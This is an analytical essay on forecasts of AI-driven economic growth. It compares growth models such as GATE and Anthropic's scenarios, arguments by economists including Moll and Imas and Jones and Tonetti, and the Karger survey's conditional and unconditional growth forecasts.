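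Korinek and Suh attach no probabilities to their scenarios. They rank tasks by complexity and assume machines can do every task below a frontier that rises exponentially. In the business-as-usual scenario, complexity has no ceiling, so people always have some work that machines can't do. In the two AGI scenarios, machines can do every task after 20 years or after 5. Output grows about 19% a year in the 5-year scenario, doubling every four years, and 18% a year in the 20-year scenario. One might expect the rates to be similar, because the growth rate $sA - d$ (the saving rate times output per unit of capital, minus depreciation) doesn't depend on when machines become able to do every task.

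Cunningham lists the 18% beside several ten-year estimates, but the 2024 paper it comes from assumes full automation within 20 years. Full automation could therefore come as late as 2044, so the 18% may not apply to any part of the next decade.

### Objections to the conditional results

Bottlenecks are the main objection to Davidson's 60%. Mining, experiments, regulation and human adjustment may all be too slow for an economy to double every three years, however many AI workers it has. Davidson replies that the incentives to remove bottlenecks would be enormous and that only one country would need to remove them. He adds that large economies have already grown by 10% a year and that people manage businesses growing by 30%.

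The comparison with businesses is weak, because a firm growing by 30% can hire workers and buy materials from the rest of the economy, but the world economy as a whole cannot. Davidson says he has done very little research on this question, though his estimate depends heavily on it. If the chance of a decisive bottleneck were 75% instead of 25%, his 60% would fall to 20% and his overall probability would fall to about 10%.

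Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections and take regulation especially seriously. Governments could restrict large training runs, ban AI from courts and hospitals, or limit the use of data. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the rules would have to last for decades and cover most of the world, even as training became cheaper and governments feared falling behind militarily. They give the example of England, which banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution but failed to stop the technology from spreading.

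England was trying to keep a technology for itself, though, and did not want to limit its use at home. The example shows that machines are hard to contain, but it is weaker evidence of whether governments would let AI replace doctors or judges. If $\rho$ is strongly negative, a delay in allowing AI into a few essential occupations could be enough to hold growth down.

Epoch AI argues that the world could use about 1,000 times as much energy and build on roughly 100 times as much land as it does now. If energy use rose in proportion to output, growth of 30% a year would reach that energy limit after 26 years. That leaves room for a long period of explosive growth, but a limit on the economy's size doesn't show that anyone could build power stations fast enough to expand supply by 30% every year.

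Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios assume that the complexity of human work has a limit that machines can reach. Their business-as-usual scenario assumes there is no such limit. The model cannot show which assumption is right.

### How GATE gets to 20% and 30%

The GATE model connects investment, AI and output in a loop. Investment pays for chips and for research that improves chips and software. The chips and software determine effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software. Once the computing used to train AI passes a threshold, each tenfold increase lets AI do the same additional share of tasks, until it can do them all. AI workers, people and capital then produce output, part of which is reinvested.

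A hypothetical "social planner" makes every investment decision to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. Building too quickly raises costs, which stops the planner from expanding everything at once. Epoch AI holds TFP constant, so AI affects output only by adding labour, and the economy moves toward the simple $Y = AK$ case. Epoch AI left out AI's effect on general research partly because it could make growth accelerate without limit, which the model's solution method can't easily handle.

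Potlogea and Ho were surprised that growth in GATE's default run may pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. The probability of such growth therefore depends on whether AI will be able to do 30% of tasks, which is more likely than full automation, and on whether the run's other assumptions hold.

The task formula above suggests why 30% might be enough. With $\rho$ at −0.65 and 70% of tasks left to people, output is about 2.5 times as large. Growth averages 20% a year if that increase takes five years, but less than 5% if it takes twenty, so the speed of automation matters as much as the share of tasks. The formula is only a rough guide to GATE, in which AI labour is limited and the matching capital takes time to build. For comparison, in the extreme scenario of Korinek, Jones and colleagues, people use AI in 30% of all work by 2030, yet it adds less than five percentage points a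 year to growth.

The pace of change in GATE depends on investment, which is also where the model differs most from what has happened. In the default run, the planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho contrast this with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had promised for their Stargate data centres. They explain that the potential gain is also large, since the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. Real investors may hold back because they would capture only part of the gains, fear regulation or taxes, or doubt that full automation is possible.

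Potlogea and Ho conclude that the world may be investing too little in AI, but allow that investors may see something missing from the model. The gap between actual investment and the model's is at least as good a reason to doubt the model as to think the world is underinvesting. It also affects the result for 30% of tasks, because that run starts with investment at nearly a quarter of world output.

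They tested the model against three other objections by adding optional settings:

- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they do less of it.
- Investors see a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over cannot move to other tasks.

With all three settings switched on, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho emphasise that explosive growth still occurs around full automation, and that the settings dampened growth less than they had expected. But the settings raise the share of tasks AI must be able to do for 30% growth from 50–70% to nearly all. The finding that partial automation is enough for explosive growth is therefore much less secure than the finding for full automation.

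These tests do not address some objections. GATE ranks all tasks on one scale of difficulty and does not separate office work from physical work, though AI has progressed more slowly on physical work. It also does not model robots explicitly or include a delay between AI being able to do a task and firms using it. Other critics consider GATE too cautious because it leaves out AI's effect on TFP and the possibility that AI improves its own software very rapidly. Potlogea and Ho take the criticism from both sides as a reason for moderate confidence. It is a good reason for wide uncertainty, but the omissions may not cancel out.

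Erdil has said that he does not personally predict 30% average US growth over the next ten years. This is consistent with GATE's result, which Cunningham describes as 30% growth *by* 2035, because growth that rose steadily from 3% to 30% over ten years would average only about 16%. It is also consistent with the even odds that Erdil and Besiroglu gave for the century as a whole.

### What a model run can support

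If a model run produces explosive growth, anyone who says such growth is impossible even with full automation has to name an assumption that fails, such as the cost of AI workers, the saving rate or the absence of some slow input like land. Runs can also show which assumptions matter most. In GATE, a reader can change the training requirement or $\rho$ and see how much growth changes.

Potlogea and Ho write that their simulations produce significant accelerations "more often than not", but that frequency depends on which settings they tried, so it isn't the probability of an acceleration. GATE users can choose a preset that puts every parameter at its 95th-percentile value, but the result is not the 95th percentile of growth. If just two independent parameters each have a 5% chance of exceeding their chosen values, the chance that both do is 0.25%.

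All the models produce fast growth because they assume that investment can multiply labour. Their agreement suggests that the result holds across different ways of writing the equations, but it doesn't show that the assumption is true. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves warn that the equations extend growth theory beyond the conditions in which economists have tested it.

None of these works includes both the probability of its condition and the expected growth rate if that condition holds, and an unconditional forecast needs both. Davidson comes closest, but he gives the chance that growth will exceed 30% rather than the expected growth rate if the virtual worker arrived.

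## What economists expect if AI advances quickly

In 2026, several economists published growth figures that assume rapid AI progress, though some made that assumption only for the sake of argument. Their figures range from about 4% to 15% a year. If economists forecast slower growth than AI companies only because they expect AI to improve more slowly, these figures would be close to the companies' own.

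### Claims from AI companies and their circle

*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Ben Moll and Alex Imas, 2026) quotes the first three claims in the table. The other two date from September and October 2026.

| Speaker | Claim | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI could push growth to something like 10–15% a year | Unclear: a possibility with no probability |
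| Leopold Aschenbrenner, former OpenAI researcher | The decade ahead could see growth of 30% a year and beyond | Unclear, with an implied condition |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | People should plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s | Close to unconditional, but the rate is unclear |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX | AI will roughly double US growth next year, to 4% | Unconditional |
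| Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder | US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI spreads through the economy in the coming year | Conditional |

Amodei hedged his figure heavily. In a longer quotation in e15's Czech article *Umělá inteligence nastupuje, ale k 15procentnímu růstu má daleko*, he offers 5, 10 and 15% and adds that nobody has a scientific way to calculate such numbers. Moll and Imas themselves consider about 5% reasonable. Aschenbrenner's sentence comes from a chapter on the step from AGI to superintelligence, so its implied condition is AI well beyond human ability. Both men say that fast growth *could* happen, which is compatible with almost any probability above zero.

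Douglas makes a stronger claim, because advising people to plan for something implies that it is likely. Moll and Imas take him to mean growth of 100% a year, but the passage they quote includes no time period. Two doublings over ten years would require average growth of about 15% a year, and three would require about 23%.

Musk endorsed Douglas's post, but his own guess for next year (reported in The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*) is no higher than Moll and Imas's baseline.

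Clark's $44 trillion figure comes from a set of scenarios that Anthropic published in September, and he gave its condition when he cited it, according to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*. He seems to doubt that the condition will hold. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), he expects AI to get "really, really good" but to enter the economy more slowly. The $44 trillion is therefore not his forecast. When he defended the figure, though, he said that it followed from the technology continuing to improve and left out adoption, which is also part of the condition.

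Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) is more definite than any of them, forecasting growth of at least 30% by 2040. Moll and Imas consider even 10% extremely unlikely within 10–15 years. Both views are unconditional and concern the same quantity over nearly the same years, so they conflict.

### Highly capable AI and growth of 4–5%

Moll and Imas call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities is already happening, yet they suggest 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline for growth. They say they aren't making a forecast, but their phrase "extremely unlikely" is a judgement about probability. Because they think the condition already holds, $p$ in the earlier formula is close to 1, and their unconditional view is nearly the same as their conditional one, $g_1$.

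In August 2026, Moll and a partner bet on a related claim, staking $240,000 against $60,000 from three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Moll's side loses if US GDP per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not be enough.

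If the winners take the losers' whole stake, the bet is worth making for MacAskill's side when the chance of such a year is above 20%, and for Moll's side when it is below. Both could accept the bet if, for example, MacAskill's side thought the chance was 25% and Moll's side thought it was 15%. Neither side has to expect 15% growth, and the bet is not a forecast of average growth over the decade.

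Moll and Imas recommend first estimating people's incomes in 15 years, then working out the growth rate needed to reach them. For an economy to double in that time, it must grow by 4.7% a year, and to grow tenfold it must grow by 16.6% a year. If growth rose steadily from today's 2%, it would have to reach about 7.5% by 2041 for the economy to double by then. This arithmetic shows how large an increase in income a double-digit forecast implies. It is weaker as evidence against such a forecast, because people judge which incomes are plausible from their experience of slow growth.

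### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model produces explosive growth once capital can replace labour, but they argue that the real economy would grow this way only if five assumptions all held. AI researchers and other economists had already answered versions of several of their objections to these assumptions.

Firms would first have to automate work quickly and throughout the economy. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on explosive growth, Besiroglu, like Davidson, cites past growth of 10% a year or more. His examples are economies that were catching up with richer ones. They could copy methods that already worked elsewhere, whereas firms adopting AI have to work out many of their methods as they go.

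Rapid growth may not require automating the whole economy, however. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% while people still do all the physical work and about half of the cognitive work. AI's share of all tasks rises from 1.4% in mid-2026 to 30% at the start of 2030, so the speed of automation matters more here than its breadth. Potlogea and Ho similarly found growth above 20% in the GATE model with 30% of tasks automated.

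People would also have to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. If AI made legal documents almost free, people would want more of them, but probably not enough to keep total spending on them as high as before. Once that spending is small, further savings add little to GDP. People would spend the money they saved on things AI had not made cheaper. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", which Imas defined on the Dwarkesh Podcast as products that people value partly because a human was involved. Live music might be an example.

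Erdil and Besiroglu concluded in 2023 that production bottlenecks do not decisively rule out explosive growth. Moll and Imas could agree, because they claim only that such growth is very unlikely.

Someone must also buy the extra output, and firms must invest to produce it. New workers are also new customers, whereas an AI system's earnings go to its owner. In the extreme scenario, workers' total income in 2030 is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81% higher. Governments could redistribute some of that capital income. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income at the level it would have reached without AI. But their model omits how job losses can reduce demand, so it cannot be used to test whether weak demand would limit growth.

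The extreme scenario's 32% gain in GDP depends on how investment responds. The gain falls to 21% if capital responds only weakly to higher returns, and rises to 43% if investors supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return.

AI-driven cyberattacks could destroy some of the gains. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that the damage might be large because disrupting one step in a chain of production can cause very large losses, and someone could use a highly capable AI to hack the financial system. But a single attack lowers output only once, so attacks would have to recur, or make firms wary of using AI at all, to hold growth down for 15 years.

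The fifth assumption is that AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, research adds little by 2030, partly because it gets the same share of GDP with or without AI. A GDP gain of about a third therefore raises research spending by only a third, which would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10% but raises it by only 0.6% by 2030.

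Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an online guide to the scenarios, reports that more than one economist who reviewed a draft thought it might underestimate AI's effect on technological progress. Korinek also co-wrote, with Davidson and two others, a 2026 paper in which research produces an explosive acceleration, which the scenario model cannot generate.

The extreme scenario is a counterexample to the claim that all five assumptions must hold, because growth reaches 15% with almost no contribution from research. The claim is easier to defend for sustained double-digit growth, because without better technology the savings from automating a fixed set of tasks eventually run out.

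Moll and Imas add that GDP may miss part of what people gain from AI. Someone who uses a chatbot at home instead of paying an adviser may be better off even as measured output falls. A person could therefore expect daily life to change very quickly without expecting double-digit GDP growth, so part of the dispute may be about what GDP counts.

### How the remaining human tasks hold back growth

The objection about spending is a version of what economists call weak links. When an economy needs many tasks done together, the tasks that improve slowly limit how much it gains from improvements in the others. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds weak links into a growth model and uses evidence from past automation to estimate how much they matter.

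Automation accounts for around half of past US growth, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the two economists. They find that, within tasks, capital's productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than labour's. The paper is preliminary and its estimates have changed. The February abstract, which Marginal Revolution reprinted, gave a gap of at least five points on a somewhat different comparison.

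A simplified version of the accounting shows why automation can be so important and still raise growth slowly. Productivity growth is roughly the average of growth in each task, weighted by spending:

$$g \approx \sum_i s_i\, g_i$$

Here $s_i$ is task $i$'s share of spending and $g_i$ is the growth rate of productivity in that task. If machines take over tasks worth 10% of spending, and productivity in those tasks then grows three percentage points a year faster, overall growth rises by only 0.3 percentage points.

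The weights also change. Let $\sigma$ be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily the economy replaces other tasks with ones that have become cheaper. When $\sigma$ is below 1, spending shifts towards the tasks that stay expensive. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and machines improve three percentage points a year faster than people, spending on machine tasks falls relative to human tasks by about 1.5% a year. If machines improved 30 points faster, relative spending on their tasks would halve in under five years. Rapid progress in machine tasks therefore reduces their weight in the economy, unless firms keep automating new tasks.

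In slides from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti state as a key assumption that those new tasks are, on average, the ones with the highest labour costs. This makes automation more valuable than it would be if firms picked tasks at random. Even so, growth in their main results accelerates very slowly. The blog post *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites output only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. A 4% gain by 2040 is less than 0.3 percentage points a year.

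According to Bayesian Investor, growth in the same framework rises to 13% by 2040 if machines improve much faster, a scenario that Jones and Tonetti call "Moore's Law Everywhere" after the rapid improvement of computer chips. The simple accounting suggests this is because a machine whose productivity doubles every two years improves by about 41% a year. Moving 10% of spending to such machines would at first add about four percentage points to growth, compared with 0.3 points at the historical pace.

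Weak links alone therefore don't imply slow growth. The slow path also depends on machines improving and taking over tasks at roughly their past pace. A technologist who rejects that premise could accept the rest of the model and still expect rapid growth. Bayesian Investor disputes both the pace and the strength of the weak links, and expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow and the remaining tasks to limit growth less.

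### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios to 2030

Jones also co-wrote the Anthropic Institute paper with Korinek and colleagues. Growth in that paper is much faster than in his main results with Tonetti, and comes ten years sooner, because the paper assumes how AI will spread instead of projecting it from history.

Its calculation from capability to GDP has three steps. The first multiplies AI's reach by its use to get the share of all tasks that AI does, which is 30% in the extreme scenario. All of these tasks are in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of workers, so AI does 48% of today's cognitive work. Financial Express describes the scenario as one in which AI does almost all knowledge-based tasks, which is a much stronger assumption.

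The second step applies the task formula that Acemoglu used, which turns this share into a TFP gain of about 13%.

In the third step, firms add capital, because work that AI does without a person requires computers and other equipment. The extreme scenario assumes that 90% of AI's work is automated in this way, and the capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would be without AI. The added capital accounts for more than half of the 32% gain in GDP.

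| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | 0 | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The growth rates in the table are logarithmic, so 15.4% corresponds to an ordinary annual increase of about 16.6%. Growth at that rate would win the bet for MacAskill's side, but it is the rate for the scenario's last year. GDP rises by 40% from mid-2026 to the start of 2030, an average of about 10% a year.

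Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and write that nobody can yet rule any of them out. According to Anthropic, the extreme scenario would probably require both AI that repeatedly improves itself and rapid adoption. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show.

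Moll and Imas point out that even Anthropic's model produces double-digit growth only in its extreme scenario. Single-digit growth in the other two scenarios is little evidence that such growth is more likely, because the model's builders chose the inputs to cover a range of views.

To compare the scenarios with public opinion, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how much time it will save, among other things. They then ran each person's answers through the model. Median growth was 5.3% a year by 2030, and the middle half of results ranged from 3% to 10%. These figures are model outputs, since the survey did not ask respondents about growth. Only 3,259 respondents answered every question the calculation needs.

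The paper covers only cognitive work and stops at 2030, largely because it leaves out advances in robotics. Weak links have little effect over that period. In the extreme scenario, AI cuts costs by 55% on tasks that make up 18% of spending, which lowers total costs by about 10%. The same workers and machines could then produce 11% more even if cheap tasks could not replace expensive ones at all. Korinek and colleagues get a gain of 13% by setting $\sigma$ at 0.5, which allows some replacement.

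Substitution would matter far more if AI went on to do all cognitive work at almost no cost. The earlier formula for AI that supplies practically unlimited work on some tasks covers this case, and a $\sigma$ of 0.5 is equivalent to a $\rho$ of −1. Cognitive work accounts for about 37.4% of spending in the paper. Productivity would rise to about 2.6 times its starting level if $\sigma$ were 0.5, but to only 1.6 times if it were 0. Over ten years, those increases amount to growth of 9.8% and 4.8% a year, before any extra investment. A decade of double-digit growth from cognitive work alone could therefore depend on the value of $\sigma$, which economists have not settled. Korinek and colleagues report estimates both below and above 1, and mention that Jones and Tonetti use a value even lower than 0.5.

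### What a shared belief in capable AI leaves open

Much of the gap between 4–5% growth and 15% growth comes from the stronger assumptions behind the 15% figure. Moll and Imas accept that AI will be extremely capable. The extreme scenario also specifies how much of their work firms will hand to AI by 2030 and how much they will save. Moll and Imas can agree that these assumptions lead to 15% growth, just as they accept the textbook model's explosive growth, and still think that real firms will move more slowly. Like their premise, Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario, which produced a median forecast of 3.5%, described AI's abilities more than its use.

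People who expect the same progress in AI still disagree about how quickly it will be adopted, and the split is not simply between economists and AI companies. Clark and Moll both expect very capable AI to spread slowly, while Bayesian Investor expects early automation and growth of at least 30%. Data on how much work firms hand over to AI would help settle this, but higher scores on AI tests would not, because all three already expect AI to be highly capable.

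The same arithmetic applies to adoption as to AI's capabilities. Suppose a forecaster is certain that AI will soon be able to do most cognitive work. She expects growth of 15% in the early 2030s if firms adopt it as quickly as in the extreme scenario, and 4% if they don't. Her expected growth reaches 10% only if she thinks fast adoption is at least 55% likely. Korinek and colleagues give no probability of fast adoption, and Moll and Imas describe theirs only in words.

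## A survey that asked for both kinds of forecast

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, each respondent gave probabilities for three paths of AI progress to 2030, a forecast of US growth on each path, and an unconditional growth forecast. A reader can therefore put one group's own $p$, $g_1$ and $g_0$ into the expected-growth formula and compare the result with that group's unconditional forecast.

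### Who answered

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people predict events, ran the survey with academic economists and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy institutes), 401 members of the US public and 38 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions.

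The survey took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour and superforecasters $60, while members of the public received a flat $30 or $40. The organisers also gave prizes for the best written explanations, but not for accuracy. Despite the pay, only 147 of the 4,866 economists and AI experts they invited finished, or about 3%, and 26 of those did not meet the entry criteria. Seventy percent of the superforecasters finished.

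In their newsletter, Karger and colleagues call the 69 "leading economists". They invited Nobel laureates and other famous names, but only two of the 69 came from that list, and 63% had never published in one of the top five economics journals. The sample also leaned towards younger economists and Europeans. Just 26% had more than 20 years' experience, compared with 57% of the economists on the invitation lists.

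Karger and colleagues corrected for experience and continent by giving some economists more weight than others, with one person counting for as much as 6% of the group. The weights left the median unconditional forecast at 2.5% but lowered the median for 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario from 4.0% to 3.5%. The researchers describe such changes as small to moderate, but this reduction removes a third of the extra growth that economists expected from rapid progress.

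They also wrote to experts and superforecasters whose answers looked odd, such as those who forecast growth above 30% or whose growth forecasts did not consistently rise or fall from slow to rapid progress. Respondents could change their answers or keep them. Karger and colleagues removed only the answers in which the unconditional forecast lay outside the range of the person's three conditional forecasts. That left 66 economists for the earlier period and 64 for the later one. Together, the revisions and removals lowered economists' median forecast for 2025–2029 in the rapid scenario from 3.5% to 3.3%.

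### Three scenarios for AI in 2030

The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030 in research, problem-solving, creative work, independent action and robotics. The table lists some of the examples respondents read.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but few new solutions to hard problems | Automated labs with human assistants quickly improve things like solar cells | Projects that took years take days, weeks or months |
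| Freelance programming | About half of the jobs that take a person a day | Almost all jobs that take up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing | Prize-winning novels |
| Management | Well-defined tasks of up to an hour | Projects lasting several days | Running a company as well as a very good chief executive |
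| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly | Do it in any US home as fast as most people | Do it in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

An ability counts if at least one AI system can do the task about as reliably as a professional, using computing that costs no more than a professional's pay for the same time. Respondents read that regulation, social norms or slow integration could still keep such systems out of use. The cost test covers only computing, so in the rapid scenario robots that can fix any sink might still be expensive to build, and very few might exist.

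Each probability is the chance that a panel of experts, looking back at the end of 2030, would most often choose that scenario as the closest match to what happened. A world could therefore count as rapid even if it fell somewhat short of the rapid scenario's description or went far beyond it, so the chance that everything in the description comes true may differ from the 14% given to the scenario.

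### What the respondents forecast

The table shows the economists' answers. The probabilities are averages, and the growth figures are medians.

| Economists | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | – |
| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| 10th to 90th percentile | not asked | not asked | 1.2–5.5% | 1.0–4.0% |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
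| 10th to 90th percentile | not asked | not asked | 1.0–7.0% | 0.4–5.0% |

Each respondent gave their own 10th and 90th percentiles, and the table shows the median of each. The ranges therefore describe a typical economist's uncertainty and are a poor measure of how much economists disagree. In the rapid scenario, a typical economist saw a one-in-ten chance that growth in the late 2040s would be 7% or more, and the same chance that it would be 1% or less.

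The unconditional forecast of 2.5% is close to the recent five-year average of 2.4% but higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for 2025–2029. Those eight range from 1.9% to 2.1%, close to the economists' forecast for slow AI progress. Growth of 3.5% would be fast by recent standards, though US growth averaged 4.06% from 1951 to 1973, when the population was growing faster.

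The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth question covers growth only up to the beginning of that year. The 3.3% is therefore a forecast of growth in the years before AI reaches all the abilities described in the rapid scenario. Much of 2025 was also over before anyone answered. If the economy grew by 2% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 4.2% a year from 2027 to 2029 to average 3.3% over the five years.

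The second question starts in 2045, and no question covers the fifteen years in between, which include most of the coming decade. If rapid AI progress caused a boom that began in 2031 and ended by 2045, neither growth figure would show it. Karger and colleagues calculate that GDP in 2050 would be 25% larger in the rapid scenario than in the unconditional forecast, but they assume that growth changes in a straight line between the two periods.

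AI could also keep improving after 2030 in every scenario. By 2045, a world that had been on the slow path might have AI as capable as the rapid scenario describes. The later forecasts therefore compare growth when highly capable AI arrives early with growth when it arrives late, rather than with growth without it.

The groups differed more about the later period, especially under rapid progress. The last column of the next table shows disagreement within each group, measured as the range that contains the middle half of the group's central forecasts.

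| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | Unconditional median | Rapid median | Rapid, 10th to 90th percentile | Rapid, middle half of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% | 3.0–4.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% | 3.1–10.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% | 2.6–5.0% |
| General public | 3.0% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% | 3.1–7.0% |

No group's median forecast was close to explosive growth. In the rapid scenario, the AI experts' median was 5.3%, but a quarter of them forecast growth of 10% or more. The experts' median is imprecise because it comes from only 47 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.5% to 7.0%, compared with 3.0% to 4.0% for economists.

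People quote two headline figures from the survey. The economists' median growth forecast for 2045–2049 is 3.5%. Karger and colleagues say in their abstract that experts forecast growth of around 4%, which is the median for economists and AI experts together.

### Whether the forecasts fit together

For the economists' forecasts for 2025–2029, the expected-growth formula gives

$$0.386 \times 2.0 + 0.474 \times 2.6 + 0.140 \times 3.3 \approx 2.5$$

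which matches their unconditional forecast. The table repeats the calculation for every group and both periods.

| Group | Formula, 2025–2029 | Stated | Formula, 2045–2049 | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 2.8% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| General public | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 3.0% |

The only large gap is the AI experts' 0.7 points for the later period. It doesn't prove that any of them contradicted themselves, because group medians need not satisfy the formula even when each person's forecasts do. Suppose three people each consider two scenarios equally likely. One expects growth of 1% in the first scenario and 7% in the second, another expects 4% and 7%, and the last expects 4% in both. Their expected growth rates are 4%, 5.5% and 4%, so the median is 4%. But the medians for the two scenarios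 are 4% and 7%, which average 5.5%, or 1.5 points higher.

For the same reason, the close match for economists doesn't prove that each of them was consistent. Karger and colleagues compared each person's unconditional forecast with the one implied by their other answers, but flagged only gaps more than five times the size of the unconditional forecast. Someone who forecast 2.5% would have been flagged only if their other answers implied growth above 15% or below −10%. A person who expected growth of 2%, 3% and 10% in the three scenarios, and gave them the economists' average probabilities, should forecast 3.6%, but an unconditional answer of 2.1% would also have passed.

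If the medians are a fair guide, though, economists' doubts about rapid progress explain only a little of why their unconditional forecast is modest. If they became certain of the rapid scenario, raising $p$ from 14% to 100%, and kept their conditional forecasts, expected growth would rise from about 2.5% to 3.3% in the earlier period and from about 2.6% to 3.5% in the later one.

### Why economists expect modest growth from rapid progress

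Respondents also explained their forecasts in writing. Karger and colleagues used a language model to find and count the common themes, and checked the results by hand.

The economists' most common argument was that new technologies take decades to raise productivity, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. Such delays are a good reason to expect little extra growth before 2030, but a weaker reason to expect little in the late 2040s, particularly as the same economists expected AI to be widely used by then. Their median forecast for the rapid scenario was that generative AI would assist 62% of all working hours in 2050, up from about 3% in 2024.

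The median economist therefore seems to believe that even widespread use of very capable AI would add only about a percentage point to growth. The forecast for the rapid scenario in 2045–2049 is 1.0 point above the unconditional forecast and 1.5 points above the forecast for the slow scenario. Aghion and Bunel's estimate, based on electrification and information technology, is similar, at 0.8 to 1.3 points. This suggests that many economists treated AI in the rapid scenario like earlier major technologies, even though it can run companies and do years of research in weeks.

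Many respondents also mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change. These would hold growth down in every scenario, so they help explain why the forecasts are low overall, but not why rapid AI progress adds so little.

Others pointed to shortages of energy, chips and data centres. "Power plants and robots need to be built first," one wrote. Such shortages would limit how fast firms could adopt AI, though probably more in the 2020s than the 2040s. According to Karger and colleagues, some economists added that money moving into computing and data centres would not raise GDP until productivity improved. That isn't quite right, because GDP counts spending on new data centres as investment straight away, except for imported equipment.

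Some feared that rapid progress could do harm through unrest, war, a loss of control over AI, or large numbers of people leaving work. The survey's figures suggest that the last of these would have little effect on growth. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 59.1% in 2030 to 55% in 2050, which would subtract about 0.36 points a year from the growth of the workforce. The smaller fall in the unconditional forecast, from 61% to 58.3%, would subtract about 0.23 points, so the difference is roughly a tenth of a point. A catastrophe would reduce growth far more, but a small chance of one hardly changes a median forecast.

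Several economists also doubted that a developed economy could keep growing at double-digit rates, because none ever has. That record shows that such growth is hard to achieve with human workers, but it is less informative about an economy in which AI can do most of their work, because no such economy has existed.

Respondents whose unconditional forecasts for 2030 were in the top fifth emphasised scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh all these obstacles. Some doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure in such a world, and a few doubted that the United States would still exist.

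### The chart, the sample and the wording

Respondents entered their growth forecasts next to a chart of past US growth. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the chart may have pulled answers towards the historical average, and that this is one possible reason why even the AI experts forecast less growth than some people in the industry do. They report no comparison group that answered without the chart, so the size of any effect is unknown. Superforecasters gave past growth as their main reason more often than any other group. The chart may have influenced them, but starting from past rates is also a standard forecasting method.

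Respondents also read in the question that 361 experts had earlier predicted, on average, that 22.3% of a future panel would choose the rapid scenario. If they used that figure as a guide to the probabilities, it probably raised their answers, because every group's average was lower.

More seriously, few of the people who expect extreme outcomes took part. Karger and colleagues sent invitations to roughly 2,200 addresses of people at AI companies, including some duplicates, and got 30 completed surveys. People who would spend eight hours on a survey may see AI differently from their colleagues, and weighting by experience and continent cannot correct for that. The direction of any bias isn't obvious, since both enthusiasts and sceptics might have reasons to take part or stay away.

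Karger and colleagues reply that the AI experts did represent the more optimistic view to some extent. In the rapid scenario, a typical AI expert saw a one-in-ten chance that growth would average 6.5% or more even in 2025–2029. The researchers also compared their results with those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate group that answered a shorter version of the same survey in February 2026. The table gives the medians for both samples.

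| Group and sample | Probability of rapid scenario | Growth in it, 2025–2029 | Growth in it, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, main survey | 10% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Economists, February panel | 20% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
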